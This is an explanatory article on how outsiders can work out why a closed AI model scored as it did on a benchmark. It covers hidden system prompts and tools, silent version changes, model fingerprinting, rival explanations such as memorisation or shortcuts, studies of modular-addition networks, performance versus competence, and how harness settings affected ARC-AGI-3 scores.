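# Explaining a closed AI model's benchmark score from its behaviour

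## What outsiders can and cannot see when they test a closed model

A closed model is an AI model that outsiders can use only through a company's app or programming interface (API), because the company keeps the trained parameters and most of the design private. Anyone can download, run and inspect the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Researchers compare both kinds on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The published result is usually a single percentage.

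A high score on a reasoning test might come from skill at that kind of reasoning, from answers that leaked into the training data, or from a calculator that the company connected to the model without mentioning it. Someone outside the company has to choose between these explanations using inputs, outputs and a handful of settings. How well they can do this depends on which parts of the system they can see.

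### From prompt to score

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the question "Is 17077 a prime number?" and asked them to think step by step and finish with Yes or No. The right answer is Yes.

A harness is the software that feeds a benchmark's tasks to a model and collects the answers. It sends the text of each task to the API with a model name and some settings, such as reasoning effort, which makes the model write more or less intermediate text before it answers. Some testers buy access through a relay, a reseller that forwards requests to the company and can rewrite any part of them. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) altered the effort setting in requests to models from four major providers. The providers' APIs processed the altered requests without an error, and their responses did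 not show which effort setting had been used.

The company's software puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of the tester's question, and may also add notes from the tester's earlier conversations. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that most closed chat products have a system prompt that the public cannot read, and that Anthropic's Claude is one of the few for which the company publishes any part. The software may also choose which of several models receives the question.

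What reaches the model is a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words; 17077 may arrive as two or three separate pieces. The architecture is the plan of calculation that turns those tokens into a prediction, and almost all current language models use some version of a design called the transformer. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusted and that the calculation uses at every step. One run through the calculation gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The system converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next token. This drawing is called sampling. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting known as temperature, the probability of drawing token $i$ is

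$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model can answer only Yes or No, with logits of 2 and 1. It answers Yes about 73% of the time at $T = 1$, about 88% at $T = 0.5$, and nearly always at $T = 0.1$. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability at $T = 1$, here about −0.31 for Yes and −1.31 for No. A tester who sees these log-probabilities can tell how close No came, which the answer Yes alone does not show.

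Most interfaces return only the generated text, without the probabilities the model assigned to it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of these endpoints, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Even this limited output can reveal more than a company intends. Other researchers have used log-probabilities to work out the width of a proprietary model's internal vectors.

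Before answering Yes or No, a reasoning model produces reasoning tokens, which are text it writes to itself. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that some hosted services, including OpenAI's reasoning models and Google's Gemini, show users a summary of this text but hide the full version. The model may also issue a tool call, a structured request to search the web or run code, and one line of code would answer the question about 17077. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model calls a tool, the serving software of OpenAI, Anthropic and others discards the surrounding text and passes on only the structured action. Filters may then block or change the output before it reaches the tester.

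Finally, a grader, which can be a short program, another model or a person, marks the answer. Graders can also make mistakes. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" before giving its reasoning, so a response could conclude that 17077 is prime and still count as wrong.

| Stage | What outsiders can see or set | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Wording, model name, the settings on offer | Whether a relay changed any of it |
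| Company's additions | Published parts of the system prompt | Hidden instructions, stored notes on the user |
| Model | The advertised name | Weights, architecture, how many models took part |
| Reasoning tokens | Effort setting, reported token count, often a summary | The full text |
| Tool calls | Tools that the tester supplied | Tools that the company runs internally |
| Output filters | Refusals and cut-off answers | The rules, and any silent edits |
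| Answer | The text, sometimes a few log-probabilities | The rest of the probability distribution |
| Grader | Everything, if the tester runs it | The scoring details, if someone else does |

The score belongs to this whole chain, the system under test, and the model is one link in it.

### Versioning, credit assignment and information restriction

Michaelov and colleagues sort the resulting difficulties into three problems. One is the versioning problem. A result can be used to predict future behaviour only if the model's name keeps referring to the same system, and outsiders cannot be sure of this when the model is closed.

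The credit assignment problem is that outsiders cannot reliably attribute what a closed system does to the language model inside it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a system with an attached calculator that did better at arithmetic than its core model alone. If a hidden tool like that checked 17077, the correct answer is no evidence of the model's own arithmetic ability. Michaelov and colleagues currently see no reliable way around this problem. If versions stayed fixed, they would accept testing a closed model as a complete commercial product, but not using the results to explain why it performs as it does.

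Information restriction limits what a tester gets back from a closed model. Many tests of language models compare the probabilities of two continuations that the researcher has chosen. In one example, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. "Leaves" would be odd but possible and "water" would not work, so the test measures whether the model gives "leaves" the higher probability. A closed model returns only its own continuation, without the probabilities of the two words. The tester can ask it which word makes more sense, but that is a different task because it poses a question about language. Earlier work suggests that such questions favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

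How much these problems matter depends on the researcher's goal. A closed model can be used to show that some system can do a task, since one verified success is enough. Evaluating a closed model or comparing it with another is possible "only in principle", provided someone deals with the problems above, and research on internal mechanisms is impossible. Researchers disagree about whether closed models belong in scientific work at all. For someone trying to explain a score, versioning is the easiest of the three problems to deal with, because outsiders can measure it.

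### Versions that change without notice

Companies update their systems to save money, block misuse or improve answers, and they do not always announce the changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, list several incidents from 2025. Altered system prompts reached users of Grok on X three times, through rogue employees or a bad update. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before the company noticed. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

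A system can also get worse without any change to its model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a month of complaints about Claude Code to three changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt line that capped the length of its messages. The API was unaffected. A benchmark score obtained through Claude Code that April could therefore have differed from one obtained through the API, even with the same model name.

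To estimate how common silent changes are, Chauvin and Le Merrer's group sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints for more than four months and tracked the log-probabilities of the first token returned. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, where the company hosting the model had presumably changed something about how it ran. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14, on grok-4. This is mildly reassuring about the closed models in the sample, but the method works only where an interface returns log-probabilities. The group also had no ground truth to check the suspected changes against. Two of the hosting companies replied to questions about earlier suspected changes, but both declined to give details.

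The same problem is more severe when a provider retires a model. OpenAI no longer offers either GPT-3.5 snapshot from the prime-number study, so outsiders can't rerun those tests.

A closed model's answers can also vary when the model has not changed. Sampling at a temperature above zero is random by design. The logits also fluctuate between identical requests, because a server processes many users' requests in batches and the make-up of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, and because successive requests may run on different hardware. A tester who asks each question once cannot tell this noise from an update. The effect of a setting can also change over time. For one model on one type of problem, Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy gap between high and low reasoning effort on four dates and found that it ranged from 0.07 to 0.26.

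The best-known dispute over a changed model is about prime numbers. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues asked two snapshots of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. The March 2023 snapshot labelled 97.6% correctly and the June snapshot 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite", so a change in the default guess had looked like a loss of ability. They distinguished capability, which a model acquires in its long and expensive initial training, from behaviour, which cheap and frequent fine-tuning can shift in either direction.

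Chen and colleagues then revised the study to include 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June snapshot ignored the instruction to think step by step. The choice of composites probably explains most of the apparent conflict between the 84% score and the critics' judgement that all the snapshots were equally bad. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 to remove such giveaways. A rule that calls a number composite if it ends in an even digit or a 5, and prime otherwise, would score about 84% on the revised test and 50% on an equal mix of primes and the critics' composites. The match with GPT-4's score may be a coincidence, but the score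 alone cannot rule out that GPT-4 followed this rule.

### Checking that an interface still serves the same model

Asking a model for its name does not reliably identify it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and that a suitable system prompt made every substitute model give the identity it was assigned.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, describes a more workable method that needs only text. The tester first has the model propose obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and keeps those for which it repeats the same answer under varied prompts and temperatures. The answers can be wrong, since a stable error is a good identifying mark. The tester then asks all the questions again, measures how often the model's answers differ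 from the stored ones, and uses the 99% upper confidence bound on that rate as $p_0$. On a later date, or at a suspect endpoint, the tester repeats the questions and counts $k$ mismatches among $n$ valid answers. If the chance of $k$ or more mismatches under a binomial distribution with rate $p_0$ is below 5%, the test reports a different model. For GPT-6 Astra, with 538 questions and a self-disagreement rate of 1.5%, the bound is roughly 3%, so the test reports a different model at about 25 mismatches.

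Across 16 endpoints, the test detected all 155 substitutions by a model of the same or a lower price tier and raised no false alarms. A check on GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 endpoints after 179 days, ten still matched their original fingerprints, while the mismatch rate of GLM-5 had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. Anyone planning a benchmark study can collect a fingerprint on the first day and repeat the check with each later run.

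However, passing the test does not show what the company's official service contains, because the test only compares an endpoint with its own past or with that service. It did not flag any of nine endpoints running quantized models, whose weights the provider had compressed to save memory, although compression can alter answers. It also missed 13 of 85 cases in which a more expensive model had replaced a cheaper one, mostly where the claimed model was small. An unannounced upgrade of a small model could therefore raise a benchmark score and still pass the test.

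Other methods avoid these weaknesses but have different ones. Chauvin and Lalanne's group look for inputs on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first token at temperature zero, so that a tiny change in the weights changes which one it outputs. Their test often detects a single step of fine-tuning, but it fails where the interface hides the reasoning text, because the tester then never sees the first token. That excludes many of the closed reasoning models whose scores people most want explained. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the undocumented temperatures, penalties and default prompts that honest providers use, but the tester must run the claimed model's weights, so the method can't be used on closed models.

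Long conversations can also make identity tests less reliable. In Tian's experiments, a test based on "random" numbers was set up in fresh conversations and then wrongly flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations. The knowledge-boundary test, which Tian ran in a reduced version on two open-weight models, gave false alarms in only 3% of cases. Identity checks are still safer in new sessions.

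None of these tests confirms the reasoning effort. To check it, Zhang and colleagues send the same question to a relay twice, in random order, once at the effort the user paid for and once at a lower effort. If the relay has secretly downgraded the higher-effort request, either answer is equally likely to be better, so the test certifies the service only when the higher-effort answers are consistently better. This worked for 20 of 27 models.

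### Four questions inside "why did it score well?"

Even if the version has not changed and the system got 17077 and most of the other numbers right, asking why it did so can mean four different things. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions may be useless for another.

Ablation means removing one component and seeing what changes. It can help show which component produced a benchmark score: the model, a code tool, the system prompt or a long stretch of reasoning. Anthropic's engineers deleted lines from their system prompt one at a time and found that a single instruction had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Outsiders can remove only the components that the interface lets them switch off.

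17077 appears in published lists of primes, so the system could have answered from memory, from a web search or from the digits themselves. Testers can look for evidence of which it used by varying what the system could have known, for instance with numbers too large for any published list, or by searching the training data. Only the developer can search the training data of a closed model. Most open-weight models are also released without their training data, though a few, such as OLMo and Pythia, include it.

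The question about procedure is what steps led from that information to the answer. A system could divide by every prime up to the square root, check the last digit and guess, or always say "prime". These procedures agree on 17,077 but differ on a composite such as 1,147, which is 31 × 37. Composites of that kind serve as a behavioural control, a changed test condition in which rival explanations predict different results. GPT-4 failed on them in 2023, which is strong evidence that it was not reliably carrying out the division. Its written steps were much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March responses and judged the logic mostly sound, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the same kind of text and saw a list of possible divisors followed by a bare assertion that none of them divides the number. A control can rule out some procedures, but it cannot distinguish between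 those that give the same answers on every number tested.

Finally, a researcher may ask which representations or circuits inside the network carried out the procedure, such as where it encodes divisibility by 3 and which parts use that information. Answering this requires the weights, because the researcher has to read the network's internal activity while it works and then alter that activity to see whether the answer changes. Two networks can follow the same procedure with quite different internal mechanisms and give identical answers to every question, so asking more or better questions does not reveal which mechanism a network uses.

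## Listing rival explanations and what each predicts

Any process that gives the same answers to the same questions earns the same score. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one explanation. The remedy is to write down the rival explanations before testing, and the result each one predicts when the test conditions change.

### Block's lookup table

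*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers list every exchange that people could type within an hour, a vast but finite number, and keep those in which one party's contributions make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it repeats this process for each later reply.

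Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The process need not be human, and Block would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. Block denied that the table is intelligent because its programmers did all the thinking in advance, and compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Someone explaining a benchmark score can leave that dispute open, because the task is to find out which process produced the score, whether or not that process counts as intelligent.

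Nobody could build Block's machine, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about $10^{430}$ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But a benchmark has a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and a table of the answers would fit in a small file. So a lookup table is a realistic rival explanation for a score on a fixed public test. It becomes less plausible as testers add questions whose answers nobody could have stored in advance.

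### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked in real networks for different processes that produce the same answers. They trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. They used the numbers 0 to 58, so 55 + 26 = 81 wraps around to 22. Networks of different designs learned to answer all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions correctly.

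Many of these networks placed the numbers around a circle, with the number $a$ at the angle $wa$. Here $w = 2\pi k/59$, and $k$ is a whole number that training settles on. Zhong and colleagues described two ways of getting from there to the sum. A network that uses the clock algorithm adds the two angles and reads off the result. A network that uses the pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the "slice" in which the midpoint falls. The two algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ these logits:

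$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Both formulas give their highest value when $c$ is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza formula depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For example, 10 + 12 and 55 + 26 both come to 22. With $k = 1$, the clock algorithm gives the answer 22 a logit of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.99 for the first sum and 0.03 for the second, because 55 and 26 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. A trained pizza network makes up for this by combining several circles with different values of $k$. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%; with three it was 91.4%, and the full network scored 100%.

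A tester who saw only the answers could ask all 3,481 questions and still not know which algorithm a network used. Log-probabilities would help, because they would show whether the network's confidence falls as the inputs move apart. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 (confidence depends only on the distance between the inputs) to 1 (distance makes no difference). Their example pizza network scored 0.17, and their clock network scored 0.85.

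Small design changes determined which algorithm a network learned. Strengthening the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens in a transformer, shifted networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a point that depended on the network's width. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task used circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

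### What the weights leave open

Researchers can disagree about which algorithm a network runs even when they have its weights. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had published, and concluded that both run the same algorithm. They studied the joint activity of all the neurons that respond to the same value of $k$. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the activity formed a filled disc, as it would if the network added the two points as in the pizza algorithm. Even in the clock network, the neurons responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong's group had treated as the mark of the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does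 not arise in practice.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one algorithm in both networks, at a more abstract level. It compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. A group of neurons with $k = 15$ responds to numbers about four apart (59/15 ≈ 3.9), and several groups with different spacings together leave only one possible answer. According to the paper, clocks and pizzas still differ at a lower level, so part of the dispute is about how much detail belongs to "the algorithm". The two sides also disagree about whether the clock network adds angles or points, which is a factual question, even though both could inspect every weight of a tiny network.

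Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied an even smaller network, which computed XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every part of it. Many different sub-networks reproduced the full network's answers without error. The researchers then took two candidate algorithms and, for each, altered the neurons that were supposed to hold its intermediate values, to see whether the output changed as it should if the network were running that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several locations in the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, rather than require a unique one.

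Having access to a model's weights still shortens the list of rival explanations considerably. For example, someone who runs a network on their own computer knows that it has no hidden calculator, but an outsider testing a closed model often can't be sure of that.

### The standard rivals

A closed system that does well on the prime-number test may have recalled the answers from its training data, or the answers may have leaked during the test, for instance through a web search. It may have used a tool, such as a few lines of code, or relied on the last-digit shortcut. It may have learned a narrow routine, such as dividing only by the primes up to 31, which works for every number below 1,369 but fails on 1,369 (37 × 37). Or it may follow a general procedure that keeps dividing as far as each number requires.

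The table gives the result that each explanation predicts under five controls, assuming that the system scored well on the original test.

| Explanation | New items of the same kind | Switching off tools and web access | Removing the suspected cue | Altering the rule | Much larger items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answers | Score falls | Holds | Holds while the item is recognisable | Falls, and the errors are the old answers | Falls |
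| Leaked answers | Falls | Falls | Holds while the item is recognisable | Falls, and the errors are the old answers | Falls |
| Tool | Holds | Falls | Holds | Holds if the model gives the tool the new rule | Holds |
| Shortcut | Holds if the cue is still there | Holds | Falls | Falls where the cue points to the old answer | Holds if the cue is still there |
| Narrow learned routine | Holds | Holds | Holds | Falls | Falls |
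| General procedure | Holds | Holds | Holds | Falls a little | Falls a little |

The control on tools is the only one that distinguishes recalled answers from leaked ones, and the only one that clearly distinguishes a tool from a general procedure. An outsider who cannot switch off a company's internal tools cannot run this control, so the explanations in each pair become very hard to tell apart.

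Real systems can also mix these processes or fall between them. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* discusses "approximate retrieval", Subbarao Kambhampati's term for piecing together an answer from similar questions in the training data. A system that does this would handle new questions close to the training ones and fail on distant ones, so its results would match the table's predictions for a narrow routine.

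A suspicion such as "it's exploiting shortcuts" has to be made more specific before it predicts anything. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) shows how to do this. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen language models to predict people's next choices in psychology experiments. Critics had suspected that earlier models of this type ignored the experiment itself, and Oh and Gobet split that suspicion into two hypotheses. Under "history sufficiency", the model needs only a person's past choices, so deleting everything else should not make its predictions worse. Under "format sufficiency", the model also relies on the prompt's layout but not its content, so replacing the content with placeholders should not make its predictions worse.

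Neither version predicts a large loss from placeholders, because they leave both the choices and the layout in place. But the placeholders removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their scores below chance, which is strong evidence against both versions. The size of the loss is harder to interpret. A model that only lacked information should score at chance, so the odd look of the altered prompts may have caused some of the loss.

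### Working out the odds

Predictions are more useful when they include numbers. Suppose a system scores 90% on two-digit additions, and that recalling memorised sums and applying the addition rule both predict that score. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Here it is 1, whether the tester asks 20 questions or 2,000.

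Now the tester asks for the sums in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100. The memorised answer is still right whenever no column adds up to 9 or more. If that holds for about three items in ten, recall predicts 30%. Suppose that rule-use predicts 85%, allowing for some slips, and that the system gets 16 of 20 right. The number of ways to choose which 16 are right is the same under both explanations and cancels out, which leaves

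$$\frac{P(16 \text{ of } 20 \mid \text{rule-use})}{P(16 \text{ of } 20 \mid \text{recall})} = \left(\frac{0.85}{0.30}\right)^{16}\left(\frac{0.15}{0.70}\right)^{4} \approx 36{,}000$$

This result has a probability of about 18% under rule-use and about 5 in a million under recall. Even someone who first thought recall was a hundred times more likely than rule-use should now favour rule-use by about 360 to 1.

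The hidden-tool explanation might also predict 85%, since a code tool can work in base 9 too. Its likelihood ratio against rule-use would then be 1, so the test cannot separate the two. Suppose the tester began with a 60% probability for recall, 30% for rule-use by the model itself and 10% for a hidden tool. After the test, recall drops to about 0.004%, rule-use rises to 75% and the hidden tool rises to 25%. The tool is now more probable than before, although no evidence favours it over rule-use. A report that gave only the 36,000 to 1 ratio for rule-use over recall would omit the only serious rival to rule-use.

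The ratio also assumes that the 20 items are independent. If they are five templates with four near-identical versions each, and the system gets all four versions of a template right or all four wrong, the 16 correct answers amount to four successes in five, and the ratio falls to about 14 to 1. The ratio depends on the 30% prediction for memorisation too. If the tester had chosen easier sums, so that the memorised answer stayed right 60% of the time, 16 correct answers would favour rule-use by only 5 to 1. The tester should therefore fix and justify the predictions before seeing the results.

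### Explanations that nobody has listed

The calculation compares only the explanations that someone has thought of. Mitchell's essay takes two warnings about this from research on animals and infants. One concerns Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The obvious rival explanation was fraud by the trainer, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was absent, and a 1904 study concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried two other controls and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer and when the horse could not see the questioner's face. People had been unknowingly showing Hans when to stop tapping through small changes in their expressions.

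In a 2007 study, babies watched one wooden shape push a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. The researchers had run controls for simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and took the result as a preference for helpful behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the shape that pushed the climber down. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

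Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth, in which sceptical groups design controls to test each other's explanations. A single team can easily miss a cue like the bounce. Someone who explains a closed model's score can help critics by publishing the exact items and the raw answers, so that others can look for cues missing from the first list.

### Performance and competence

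Failures, like successes, have rival explanations, and one is that the test kept the system from showing what it can do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does when tested.

A closed model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the answer format or an unclear instruction hides the ability. If the format or instruction is the cause, fixing it should raise the score, and if the ability is missing, the score should stay low. Psychologists have used the same reasoning to study babies and chimpanzees. Babies know something about gravity, but their poor control of their hands hides this when they drop their toys. When psychologists show them an object that floats without support,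 they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. A chimpanzee's failure to speak might likewise be due to its vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Even with that obstacle removed, Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case that the ability was missing.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that scores overstated competence in some cases and understated it in others. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. They asked OpenAI's o3 and two other models, all from 2025, to state the rule as well as give the answer. When the puzzles came as text, with digits for colours, o3 solved 75.6% with the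 help of code, against 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% of people's.

One puzzle asked for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule, to return the second smallest of the least frequent digits, happened to give the right answer. When the puzzles came as images, the pattern reversed, and o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, so accuracy alone would have understated their grasp of the rules.

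A model's stated rule is only indirect evidence of how it reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases they checked, which makes them useful. However, when they ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The comparison with people is also limited, because people saw colours while the models received digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would fall for the same number patterns. In addition, for about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify.

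Unequal test conditions can reverse the result of a comparison between people and models. Earlier researchers had tested both on sentences with nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant noun, and the models did worse than chance in the hardest condition. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that the people had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after every answer, while the models had received nothing. When Lampinen put two example sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy", before each question, the model Chinchilla made fewer errors than people in every condition. Chinchilla was larger than the earlier models, but size does not explain the change, because without the examples it also did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. The comparison was still imperfect,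 because the people had read Italian and the models English.

Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits and adapting the task so that it tests the same ability in both. A tester might make people choose from the same fixed list of labels as an image classifier. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of anthropofabulation, the bias of judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. When Lampinen reanalysed the human answers from the grammar study, for example, people seemed to be close to chance on their early encounters with the hardest sentences, even after the 40 practice trials.

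## Separating the model from its settings, memory and tools

An unsuitable harness can hide an ability just as an unclear instruction can. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The player sees a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells, has a few buttons but no instructions, and must work out the rules and the goal. A model receives each grid as text. The score compares the number of actions the player needs on each level with the median for people who completed that level, so a player who finishes a game but uses more actions than the median scores less than 100%. Some of the games are public, but ARC Prize uses a "semi-private" set for official scores and requires the companies it tests not to retain the data.

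### Three reasoning failures

Early scores were very low. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the two models and their reasoning text. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

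They attributed the scores to three failures. The most common was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus had identified by the fourth step that one button rotated a container and by the sixth that another dipped it in paint. But it never combined these facts into a plan to reproduce a target picture by turning the container and then dipping it.

Models also failed by mistaking a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a ball. Models could also win a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept its theory and never recovered.

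ARC Prize also observed that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often stated the right idea but failed to use it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

All three explanations are about how the models reason, not the harness. ARC Prize's method already called for caution, because the reasoning it diagnosed did not come from the run that produced the 0.43%. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning text in the standard tests, so ARC Prize read text from a separate "analysis mode" that prompted the model for more explicit descriptions.

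### Two changed settings

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official test. The score puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model could no longer see its early moves either.

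OpenAI reran the public games through its newer programming interface, the Responses API, with two settings changed. It kept the reasoning from earlier turns, and it used compaction, which summarizes the older history, instead of truncation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

The fall in tokens is itself evidence for the memory explanation. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the game again before the next one, so it should write less per move once it can keep its reasoning. If the model had simply been poor at such games, there would be no particular reason to expect it to write less while scoring higher.

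### What the July result overturns

OpenAI's result is strong evidence that the harness was lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's score. It does not show that ARC Prize had misdiagnosed the earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because OpenAI's comparison did not include them.

Some of GPT-5.5's behaviour is consistent with its reasoning being lost between turns. If a model identifies the right idea on one turn but has no access to that reasoning on the next, it will probably go back to guessing. A model that is bad at sticking to a plan would do the same, so the replays fit both explanations. Rerunning GPT-5.5 with its reasoning kept between turns would distinguish them.

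Truncation is easier to rule out for the early mistakes. The boards have up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold about 42 full boards. If the May tests used the same limit, nothing had dropped out of the history when Opus failed to combine its two discoveries at steps 4 and 6. Truncation could have contributed to an error in another game, where Opus discovered a new mechanic at step 227 and then began to rely on rules that didn't exist.

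It is less clear whether Opus also lost its reasoning between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features the Claude API already offered. If Opus kept its reasoning, its May diagnosis is largely unaffected.

OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it sells the interface that produced the higher score and recommended that other testers use the same settings. It ran the comparison on public games, which any developer can practise on, but practice would not easily explain the gain because the model and the games were the same in both conditions.

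The new settings also didn't remove the whole shortfall. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, about ten points more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3%. The May diagnosis could still explain part of that gap.

### Which harnesses make a fair test

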